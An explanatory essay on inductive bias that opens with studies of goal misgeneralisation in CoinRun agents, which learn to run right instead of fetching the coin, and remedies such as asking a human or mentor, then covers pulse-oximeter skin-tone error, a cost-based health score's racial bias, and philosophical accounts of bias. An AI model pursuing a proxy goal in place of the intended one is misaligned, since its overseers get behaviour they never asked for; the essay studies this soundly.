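If the data fit two goals, the agent could ask its designers which one they meant. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their program compared the new screens with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a picture representing each and chose the second. The agent then trained on the program's estimate of that reward. A "prudent" version was not told which reward was meant and tried to earn both.

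| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Both candidate rewards, no human answer | 65.42% |
| One human answer | 71.70% |

A single answer clearly helped, and the agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The answer also helps only if the right reward is among the candidates. Two of the five researchers worked for the company Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

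Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent trained with the coin in random places. In one set of tests, the agent asked whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results under all five measures of uncertainty tested, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to be useful.

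To see what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first took the screen as input, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the first agent's internal numbers. It asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. Unlike Qwen3-VL-8B, which contained the correct order of objects but made too little use of it, this agent seems to lack the information it would need to notice that a coin is in the wrong place.

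Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could do the intended task after a little extra training. If the coin agent would first have to learn to detect coins, it might not meet that condition, even though it is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation.

Later work has generalized the problem of asking for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests in which an agent must decide when to hand control to an expert, even though it never worked with one during training.

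Another approach is to make the agent's rules readable, so that a person can find mistakes before using the agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose rules form a decision tree, a series of simple tests that lead to an action. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid, with lava in a fixed place. A person could see from the tree that the agent had learned a route that worked only for this layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck is closer to losing a skill than to pursuing the wrong goal, so the test doesn't show that the method would catch an agent like the one in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent also works from pixels, and a tree that tested thousands of them would be much harder to read.

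## Medical devices and scores that generalise wrongly about people

Medical devices and programs need assumptions to interpret incomplete data, and patients can be harmed when an assumption suits one group better than another. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a person's blood, tends to give higher readings in people with dark skin. A score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were less ill.

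### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a percentage

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the share of it that has oxygen attached. Analysing blood from an artery is the most accurate way to measure saturation, but it is invasive and gives a figure for only one moment. *Exploring the bias* explains that an oximeter is painless and works continuously. It usually shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through a finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared.

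Skin, bone and veins absorb light too. The device separates out the arteries by using the pulse, because arteries swell with each heartbeat and briefly block a little more light. For each colour, it divides the part of the signal that varies with the pulse (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then compares the two colours:

$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

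A higher R means less oxygen. Theory alone does not give an accurate saturation for each value of R, because tissue scatters the light and the two colours take different paths through it. Manufacturers therefore calibrate the device on volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and take blood samples. A curve fitted to these results converts R into a percentage. A common textbook approximation is

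$$\text{saturation (\%)} = 110 - 25R$$

so an R of 0.8 gives a reading of 90%. This curve is the oximeter's inductive bias. It assumes that light passes through the user's finger as it passed through the volunteers' fingers.

### Why skin pigment changes the reading

Skin colour can affect the reading because the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters produce a band of wavelengths. If the light had a single wavelength, melanin, the main skin pigment, would have no effect. Melanin does not pulse, so it would dim the steady and varying parts of the signal in the same proportion and cancel out when the device divides one by the other. But melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this light less, which lowers R and raises the reading.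 In an invented example, if pigment lowered R from 0.80 to 0.76, the reading would rise from 90% to 91%.

Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the error to this spread of wavelengths. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of the band also affected the size of the error. A small trial, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, provides some direct evidence. As the participants' oxygen fell, LED oximeters read progressively higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. A prototype using lasers, which emit a much narrower band, showed almost no difference.

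The same R can therefore come from a light-skinned finger with more oxygen or a dark-skinned finger with less. The oximeter doesn't measure skin colour, so its data can't distinguish the two cases, and a curve based mainly on light-skinned volunteers gives a reading closer to the first. Adding dark-skinned volunteers wouldn't remove the error if everyone still shared one curve, because an average curve would read slightly high for some people and slightly low for others. But the manufacturer could then measure the error before selling the device.

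### What hospital records showed

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan used existing patient records to compare oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. The first group had 1,333 white and 276 Black inpatients who were receiving oxygen at the university's hospital between January and July 2020. The second had 7,342 white and 1,050 Black intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

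They looked for occult hypoxaemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses. They defined it as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%. The table shows how often this happened among readings in that range.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

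The oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The Michigan figures barely changed when adjusted for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation, or when patients with diabetes were left out.

These percentages depend partly on how common low oxygen is in each group. Suppose an oximeter reads 92–96% in 20% of patients whose oxygen is very low and in 50% of all other patients, whatever their skin colour. If 10% of a group have very low oxygen, about 4% of the group's readings in that range will come from patients with very low oxygen. If 20% have it, the figure rises to 9%, although the device is just as accurate. Sjoding's team also reported how well the oximeter ranks low-oxygen samples below the others, which does not depend on how common low oxygen is. On this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the oximeter scored 0.84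 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients at Michigan, so at least part of the gap came from the accuracy of the readings.

A larger study of US records gave a similar result. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it covered more than 128,000 pairs of measurements from over 26,000 adults in intensive care or surgery at three medical centres. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were still significantly more likely to have occult hypoxaemia, which is low oxygen that the oximeter misses. In other hospital records, patients with occult hypoxaemia later had more organ failure and were more likely to die in hospital, although they had seemed about as ill as other patients at first. This doesn't prove that the missed readings caused the deaths, because low oxygen is itself a sign of serious illness.

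All these studies used the patient's recorded race as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for skin colour. This proxy is crude because skin colour varies widely among people who report the same race.

### A study that measured skin colour

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided this problem by measuring skin colour with a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects. They planned the study in advance and recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five cheap models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the covid-19 pandemic. Staff recorded the oximeter readings immediately before taking a blood sample, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements.

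At the same true saturation, the five models read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. Even this small difference mattered because the NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, between 1.2% and 26.9% of readings for light skin were above 94%, depending on the model, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

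A small shift can have this effect because many readings lie close to the threshold. In an invented example, two patients each have a true saturation of 92%. The oximeter reads 0.75 points too low on average for the first and 0.75 points too high for the second, and individual readings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 5% of the first patient's readings will be 95% or higher, compared with 19% of the second's.

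The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy would not reveal this difference. It combines the average error (the bias, in the statistical sense) with the random variation:

$$A_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign of the bias, so both patients in the example get the same value, about 2.1 points. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in this measure across skin tones, even though the rates of missed low oxygen differed greatly.

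They also found that oximeters can do better on dark skin in some ways. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms. All five models read too low when saturation was high, so the higher readings in these patients could be closer to the truth in that range. But missing low oxygen is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. Thomas Valley, a critical care doctor who worked on the 2020 study and co-wrote an editorial about this one, told HealthDay that a falsely normal reading might lead an ambulance crew to leave someone at home or a hospital not to admit them.

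### How much of the gap is due to pigment

Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which weakens the pulse signal. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that poor blood flow increases the error linked to dark skin, so the gap could be smaller among the home users for whom the NHS bought the devices. Illness can't account for the whole gap, because Martin and colleagues also describe a laboratory study in which healthy volunteers breathed air with little oxygen while wearing 11 different oximeters, and nine performed worse on the volunteers with the darkest skin.

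Earlier prospective studies disagreed. One study of 394 intensive care patients found a larger error in patients with darker skin, while another of 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients found that skin tone had no effect. Both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone, which may have made a real difference harder to detect. The second study also included less severely ill people, who may have had better blood flow and higher oxygen levels.

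Timing is another source of error in the hospital records. A patient's oxygen can change a good deal in ten minutes, so some apparent oximeter errors may be real changes between the reading and the blood sample. This would affect both groups, and would widen the gap between them only if Black patients' oxygen was less stable or more often low. The English study largely removes this problem and still finds a difference between the groups.

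Pigment therefore very probably raises the readings of many oximeters, by about one percentage point in the models that Martin and colleagues tested. Nobody has established how much of the threefold gap in the US records this effect explains. The hospitals in those records used different devices, and Martin and colleagues warn against applying their results to hospital-grade models.

A similar uncertainty affects newer findings about sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which airflow sensors detected breathing events. Scoring based on oxygen levels picked up about 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones. The oximeter may read too high in Black participants as their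 oxygen falls, which would make the dips look shallower. But the groups could also differ in how far their oxygen actually drops during an event.

### Where the US rules stand

In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, recommended but did not require that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias* reports that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested a diverse group without saying so in the summary, but a doctor choosing a device would have no way of knowing.

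In January 2025, the FDA proposed stricter recommendations in a draft guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the draft asks for at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. Researchers would assess skin tone with both a ten-shade colour chart and an instrument. The draft also limits how much the average error may vary with skin tone.

In April 2026, the FDA's web page for *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) still labelled the new recommendations a draft that was not for implementation, and even a final version would not be binding. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a document on the evidence for pulse oximeters under a new title. It appears next to several documents that NSF's *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026* lists as "under construction".

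Experts disagree about whether the draft is good enough. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick and colleagues called it a great step forward but warned that, without refinement, it could have unintended negative consequences. They also noted that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago. Martin and colleagues object that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between very light and very dark skin. That is about the largest difference they found, and differences of this size produced very unequal rates of missed low oxygen.

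Manufacturers have begun to advertise their results by skin tone. Philips (2026) says the accuracy of a newly cleared sensor varied by less than 0.5% between people with light and dark skin, over oxygen saturations from 85% to 100%. The company is describing its own tests, and a figure averaged over such a wide range doesn't show how often the sensor would miss low oxygen near a treatment threshold.

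### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The health-care score had a different fault. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example of this software at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

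The program took a year of insurance data, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, and predicted what each patient's care would cost the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra help. Doctors reviewed those above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for it.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

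Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Every patient in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers. Poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. They also cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. A program that predicts cost accurately will reproduce these differences even if it has no information about race.

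The manufacturer used cost because insurance records measure it well, sicker patients cost more on average, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Other companies, academic groups and government agencies made the same choice. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the published study did not name the product or its developer.

### What changed when the target changed

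Obermeyer and colleagues first used a simulation to estimate how many Black patients should have qualified. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new program might not reach that share, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, whereas the simulation used their actual illnesses.

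Their next experiment was more realistic. They trained three new models on the same patients with the same method and again left out race. The models differed only in their target, the quantity they learned to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
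| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and made the model only moderately worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might therefore see little reason to prefer one model to the other.

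The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. In this national sample, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

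Human review had corrected much less of the error. Doctors' decisions produced a programme that was 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

The new target also has weaknesses. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may have more conditions than their records list. In that case, the study would understate the gap. The health systems also assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, and the study didn't test this. Some very ill patients may already have all the care that could help them, while others with fewer conditions might benefit more.

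### Two faults that need different remedies

The makers of the oximeter compared R with the right target, oxygen measured in blood, which is what doctors want to know. But the volunteers did not represent everyone who would use the device. This is a kind of distribution shift, like the tilted cameras that caused errors in the street-scene networks. Testing the device on more varied people exposes the error, and a narrower light source or a measurement of skin colour can reduce it.

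The remedy for the health-care score was to change its target. Training it on more varied patients would not have corrected it, because it already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. More data of the same kind would only have improved its predictions of cost, which was the wrong target. Choosing the wrong target corresponds to reward misspecification, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward was correct.

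The two faults also require different checks. To find the oximeter's error, researchers had to compare its readings with blood samples separately for each skin tone, because an overall average can hide the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found the score's fault because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. Comparing the score with costs alone would not have been enough, even with separate averages for each group. Independent researchers can rarely check scores this way, because companies usually keep the details of these programs private.

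## What separates a useful assumption from a harmful one

The assumption that light comes from above helps people far more often than it misleads them, while the assumptions in the oximeter and the health-care score put some patients at a disadvantage. All of these assumptions fill a gap in the data, so that alone can't make an assumption harmful. The table shows how the main cases differ.

| Case | What the data leave open | Assumption | Where it came from | When it fails | Can the system notice? | Who pays |
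|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined robot | Bump or pit | Light comes from above | Its designer | Lamps are in the floor | Not from its pictures | Its owner |
| Human vision | Bump or hollow | Light comes from above | Inheritance, experience or both | A photograph is lit from below | Often, from other cues | The viewer |
| Flying insects | Which way is up | The brightest direction is up | Evolution | A lamp is nearby | Apparently not | The insect |
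| Ingenuity | Speed and height | The ground is flat and has visible detail | Its engineers | It flies over craters or smooth sand | Only the lack of detail | NASA |
| Street-scene depth networks | Size and distance | Objects stand on a flat road seen by a level camera | Training pictures | The camera tilts | No | Road users, if a car relies on the network |
| CoinRun agent | Which goal earned the reward | Going right earns the reward | Training levels | The coin is elsewhere | No | Nobody outside the game |
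| Pulse oximeter | Less oxygen or less pigment | Every finger transmits light as the volunteers' fingers did | Calibration | The user has darker skin than most volunteers | No | Patients with dark skin |
| Health-care score | Less illness or less spending | Cost reflects need | The choice of target | Equally ill people receive unequal care | No | Black patients |

Who is harmed by a mistake affects how soon anyone corrects it. Ingenuity's engineers lost their own helicopter and investigated the crash. A hospital that relies on a high oximeter reading may never learn that the patient was short of oxygen. The company that sold the health-care score did not have to treat the patients whom the score ranked too low.

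### Why accuracy is not enough

The imagined robot can be right about the lamps and still do badly by acting on what it sees. When a patch is bright at the top, the robot should roll on only if

$$P(\text{pit}) \times \text{cost of a pit} < \text{cost of a detour}$$

On the original course, 10 of every 105 patches with a bright top are pits, so P(pit) is about 0.095. Suppose a detour has a loss of 5 and crossing a bump has a loss of 0. If falling into a pit has a loss of 20, the expected loss from rolling on is 1.9, and the robot should go ahead. If falling into a pit has a loss of 100, the expected loss is 9.5, and the robot should take the detour. The better choice changes when the loss from a pit is 52.5, even though the probability of a pit and the evidence for it stay the same.

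Over 300 patches, the more accurate policy can be the more expensive one.

| Policy | Patches classified correctly | Total cost if a pit costs 20 | Total cost if a pit costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the shading | 285 | 1,175 | 1,975 |
| Treat every patch as a pit | 200 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The calculation also depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose a hire company owns the robot and pays 20 for each fall, while the customer loses another 80 in spoiled work. Rolling on is cheaper for the company, but a detour is cheaper when the customer's losses are included. The company reaches a different answer because it leaves out those losses, not because it is mistaken about light or probability.

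### Antony: good biases in bad surroundings

The philosopher Louise Antony argues that human biases are mostly necessary and that they do harm when they operate in the wrong surroundings. She compares them to a bent coin, which lands more often on one side. A magician can use the coin to delight an audience, but it is cheating to bet with it against people who think it is fair.

Antony's main example is essentialism, the tendency to assume that the members of a category share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. Wording can trigger it. Children who heard that "Rosie is a carrot-eater" were much more likely to expect the same of others than children who heard that Rosie eats carrots whenever she can. Adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do. This generalisation is useful on a walk through long grass. When people generalise in the same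 way about an unfamiliar religious or ethnic group, they can come to believe that all its members are violent because a few are. Antony notes that people don't do this to their own groups, whose members they see as individuals.

Antony's account fits the insect, the robot in the hall with floor lamps and Ingenuity over the crater, because each had a rule that worked until the surroundings changed. Antony could also blame the health system for the error in the health-care score, since cost would be a much fairer measure of need if equally ill people received equal care. Blaming the surroundings may correctly explain how the harm arose, but it points to a slower remedy than changing the score's target, which corrected most of the error without waiting for the health system to become fair.

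The account is also so flexible that one can describe almost any failure as a mismatch between a rule and its surroundings. That description doesn't settle whether to change the rule, the surroundings or where people use the rule. When Ingenuity flew over uneven ground on Mars, changing the terrain was not an option.

Antony makes an exception for wanting a particular answer. The assumptions behind vision or language have to lead to successful predictions to be worth keeping, but a wish that something were true has no such connection to the facts. She therefore says that tobacco companies should not finance research into the health effects of smoking. She wants people with different interests to take part in research, so that no group with a common interest controls it. The hire company's calculation would also benefit from including people with different interests, since a customer would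 have mentioned the spoiled work.

### Johnson and Kelly: what a bias is

Gabbrielle Johnson defines a bias by its role in settling inconclusive evidence. In her example, Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T rejects her because he believes that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary "just seems" less suitable. MatGPT, an imagined computer program, rejects her because she does not resemble the mostly male students who succeeded in the past. Only Mr. T could report his bias if asked, but on Johnson's definition all three are biased, because each goes from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

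This definition helps reveal hidden biases, but it also covers the assumption that light comes from above. Johnson accepts that the definition also needs an account of what makes some biases bad.

Thomas Kelly's 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* defines bias by what makes it bad, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. An evaluator who ignores a candidate's excellent grades departs from the norm of following the evidence, and one who doesn't respect women departs from a moral norm. This definition helps to explain why people see bias in others more easily than in themselves. Someone who checks their own judgement against their own standards will usually find that it meets them.

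Johnson raises two difficulties for the view that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm. A person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm, but we wouldn't call that a bias. The visual assumption about light is a bias, but it seems to break no norm. Kelly deals with cases like the second by distinguishing two senses of the word. Calling a person biased is a criticism, while calling a coin biased is not (*Bias*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). In the neutral sense, a bias breaks some relevant symmetry. Kelly's example is Buridan's ass, a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay that would starve if it had to treat like cases alike. A donkey that always chose the left bale would be biased but would survive. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to positing a neutral sense at all.

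Johnson thinks this example brings the two accounts together, because the donkey has no reason to prefer either bale of hay, so its choice is underdetermined. Kelly disagrees, arguing in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. One such case would be a football referee who clearly sees the ball cross the line, which settles the question, but refuses the goal because it would beat the home team.

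The disagreement matters in practice because better evidence should reduce a bias's influence if the bias fills a gap in the evidence. But the referee already has enough evidence, so another camera would help only by letting other people catch the mistake. Johnson's account describes the eight cases in the table well, because in each the data fitted more than one answer. Kelly's account better explains why Mr. T deserves blame if he has seen Mary's grades and disregards them.

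### The proxy problem

A fourth evaluator, Dr. R, tries to be fair by hiding every sign of gender and judging Mary only by her standardised test scores. Her scores are low, so he rejects her. If women do worse on these tests because they have less access to preparation, he will reject women at a higher rate, even though he never knows who is a woman. Johnson argues that Dr. R's method can still be a form of gender bias, because the unequal treatment of women explains why the scores lead to those decisions.

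*Algorithmic Bias* (Johnson, 2020) describes the proxy problem, in which deleting a sensitive attribute such as race or gender leaves correlated attributes that can stand in for it. Deleting those as well may make the judgements less accurate, because they often carry relevant information. A test score, for example, may reflect both mathematical skill and access to a tutor. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. One reason is that a program can measure how strongly two attributes are correlated, but someone has to decide whether the cause of the correlation makes it unfair to rely on it.

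Even alphabetical order can serve as a proxy for race. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calculated from US census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Such a surname raises the odds that someone is in the first group rather than the second about ninefold. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons.

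Stinson once supervised a university exam in which alphabetical order had sorted students by ethnicity almost as sharply as in Toronto. All but one of the roughly 80 students in the last section were Asian. The sorting did no harm because their hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others. Surnames correlated with ethnicity in both cases, but the correlation became a problem in Toronto because people at the end of the alphabet received less.

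The Toronto example also shows a limit of the common proposal to correct the data. Developers could have chosen a different target for the health-care score and recruited more varied volunteers for the oximeter. But the Toronto list contained no errors, and changing it would have meant changing people's names. The school boards could instead have assigned teachers to classes in random order, or spread the shortage across all the classes.

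### Munton: when a skill becomes a prejudice

Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, asks whether sight itself can be prejudiced. In an essay for iCog, she distinguishes formal bias from prejudicial bias. Any system that uses past information to interpret an ambiguous signal has a formal bias, which usually makes it more accurate. A prejudicial bias is an unfair or illegitimate influence on a judgement.

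Her test case is the same-race face effect. Most people are better at recognising faces of their own race, or of the race most common where they live. The difference develops over the first nine months of life, as infants lose the ability to tell less familiar kinds of face apart. Adults are also more accurate at reading emotions on the kinds of face they know best.

One explanation treats faces as points in a space, with similar faces close together. Experience stretches the region containing the faces a person meets most often, which makes small differences there easier to see, while faces elsewhere remain crowded together. This is an efficient way to learn because it puts the most detail where the person has needed it.

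People get no warning when they can't read a face well. Munton describes how a white person in a mostly white society might miss the distress on a Black person's face and conclude that the person feels less. The observer might also fill in the missing detail with a stereotype. She compares the visual system to someone who writes a full report on a white person and a sparse one on a Black person. We would call that writer biased, especially if the pattern continued.

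Munton argues that a formal bias can become prejudicial when a person's surroundings or aims change faster than the skill can adapt. A visual skill that serves someone well in a small village may fail them as a witness at an identity parade in a city. The visual process is the same in both places, so examining it alone would not reveal the difference. In her chapter *Bias in a Biased System*, Munton considers three possible criteria for prejudicial bias and rejects all of them. She argues that the usual standards for judging beliefs can't identify prejudicial bias, and proposes judging vision as a skill, relative to several goals that may compete.

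This improves on a general appeal to surroundings because it also takes into account what the person is trying to do. For example, the oximeter's error of about one percentage point may not matter for following a trend but can matter a great deal for deciding whether to go to hospital. But it provides no way to rank conflicting goals, and people who disagree about fairness will often disagree about that ranking.

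### Heuristics as errors or as tools

Psychologists' dispute over heuristics raises a similar question about standards. Kahneman and Tversky described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying, because newspapers report crashes but not safe landings.

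One of the best-known comparisons on Gigerenzer's side of the dispute is his 1999 study with Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein. They compared two methods on 20 real data sets. The task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate. "Take the best" checks the most reliable clue first and stops as soon as a clue favours one option. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighs all the clues together.

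Each method learned from half of the data and then predicted the other half. Regression fitted the first half slightly better, with 77% of answers correct compared with 75% for take-the-best, but take-the-best predicted the second half better, with 71% correct compared with 68%. Take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 of the 7.7 clues available.

The result reflects the trade-off between bias and variance, since regression had more weights to estimate and fitted more of the noise. It doesn't show that ignoring information is generally wise, because the heuristic was compared with ordinary regression, which lacks the kind of penalty on complicated fits that Wilson recommends. The heuristic also had to learn from data which clues were most reliable, so it would do worse if their reliability changed.

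The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people reason as probability theory requires, and Gigerenzer asked whether they get good answers. A heuristic can fail the first test and pass the second, as the robot's brightness rule does under ceiling lamps. But knowing that a heuristic breaks a rule of probability is still useful, because it suggests where to look for its failures.

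### Sorting the biases of AI systems

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) applies Kelly's idea of broken symmetry to AI and sorts biases into necessary, usually good and usually bad. Some inductive bias is necessary, as Mitchell argued. A bias is usually good if it matches a real difference in the world, reduces noise or expresses a preference people have chosen to adopt. It is usually bad if it makes a system less accurate or less fair, or damages another desirable feature, such as public trust.

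They also count some unequal treatment as unavoidable, because different measures of fairness conflict. In an invented example, a test for an illness detects 80% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, in two groups of 1,000 people. In one group 200 people are ill, so the test flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, and 67% of its alarms are correct. In the other group 400 are ill, so it flags 320 of them and 60 healthy people, and 84% of its alarms are correct. The test's error rates are the same in both groups, but adjusting it to make alarms equally reliable would make those rates unequal. Except in rare circumstances, designers have to choose which measure matters more for the task.

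The journal version, *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), puts more weight on whether a bias makes the system unacceptably inaccurate, makes it unacceptably unfair, or breaks a valid rule of reasoning. The paper does not offer these criteria as a mechanical test. In its account, even an unfair system may be acceptable if it benefits the people who do worst under it and no fairer system is feasible.

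Accuracy can depend on the target. An auditor who accepted cost as the target of the health-care score would have found no problem with its accuracy and might have ended the audit there.

### Can an accurate generalisation about people be wrong to use?

Most of the harmful assumptions so far have been false somewhere, but a statistically correct generalisation about a group can also do harm. Antony's example is that most women value family over career. She thinks this is probably true, but objects that injustice has helped to make it true, because social arrangements force women, and not men, to choose between the two. When someone uses the generalisation to explain why elite universities have few women scientists, listeners may take it to describe women's nature, and it can then help to preserve the conditions that made it true.

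Antony thinks a belief like this can meet the standards for knowledge and still be unjust to act on. According to Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, Antony recommends identifying the marker, such as being a man, and the target, such as being a philosopher, then checking whether they really go together and asking what explains the connection. If the connection is real but discrimination explains it, Antony thinks society needs correcting rather than the belief.

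Johnson replies that some of these beliefs are also faulty as beliefs. Suppose two people expect women to apologise often. One assumes that women are submissive by nature, and the other thinks that social pressure has taught them to defer. They make the same predictions today, so they are right equally often, but the first falsely assumes that women share an essence. Their predictions would differ if the pressure disappeared. Johnson is more lenient towards habits of perception that only record how often things occur together, because these assume nothing about causes.

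Munton argues that the fault lies in how people use a statistic. In an interview summarised in Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, she calls a statistic projectable if it extends reliably to new cases. In her example, a friend is wondering whether to have her Dalmatian spayed, and you tell her not to bother after finding that nearly all Dalmatians are infertile. But they are infertile because their owners have had them spayed, so the figure does not apply to her dog.

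Refusing to project a statistic to new conditions can also be a mistake. Older people may sprint more slowly partly because nobody expects them to run, but they would still be slower if expectations changed. Deciding whether to project a statistic therefore requires some knowledge of its causes, which the statistic alone doesn't provide.

A difference between averages is also weak evidence about individuals. Hear This Idea reports that men outperform women on spatial tasks by about half a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, someone who assumed that a randomly chosen man had outscored a randomly chosen woman would be wrong about 36% of the time.

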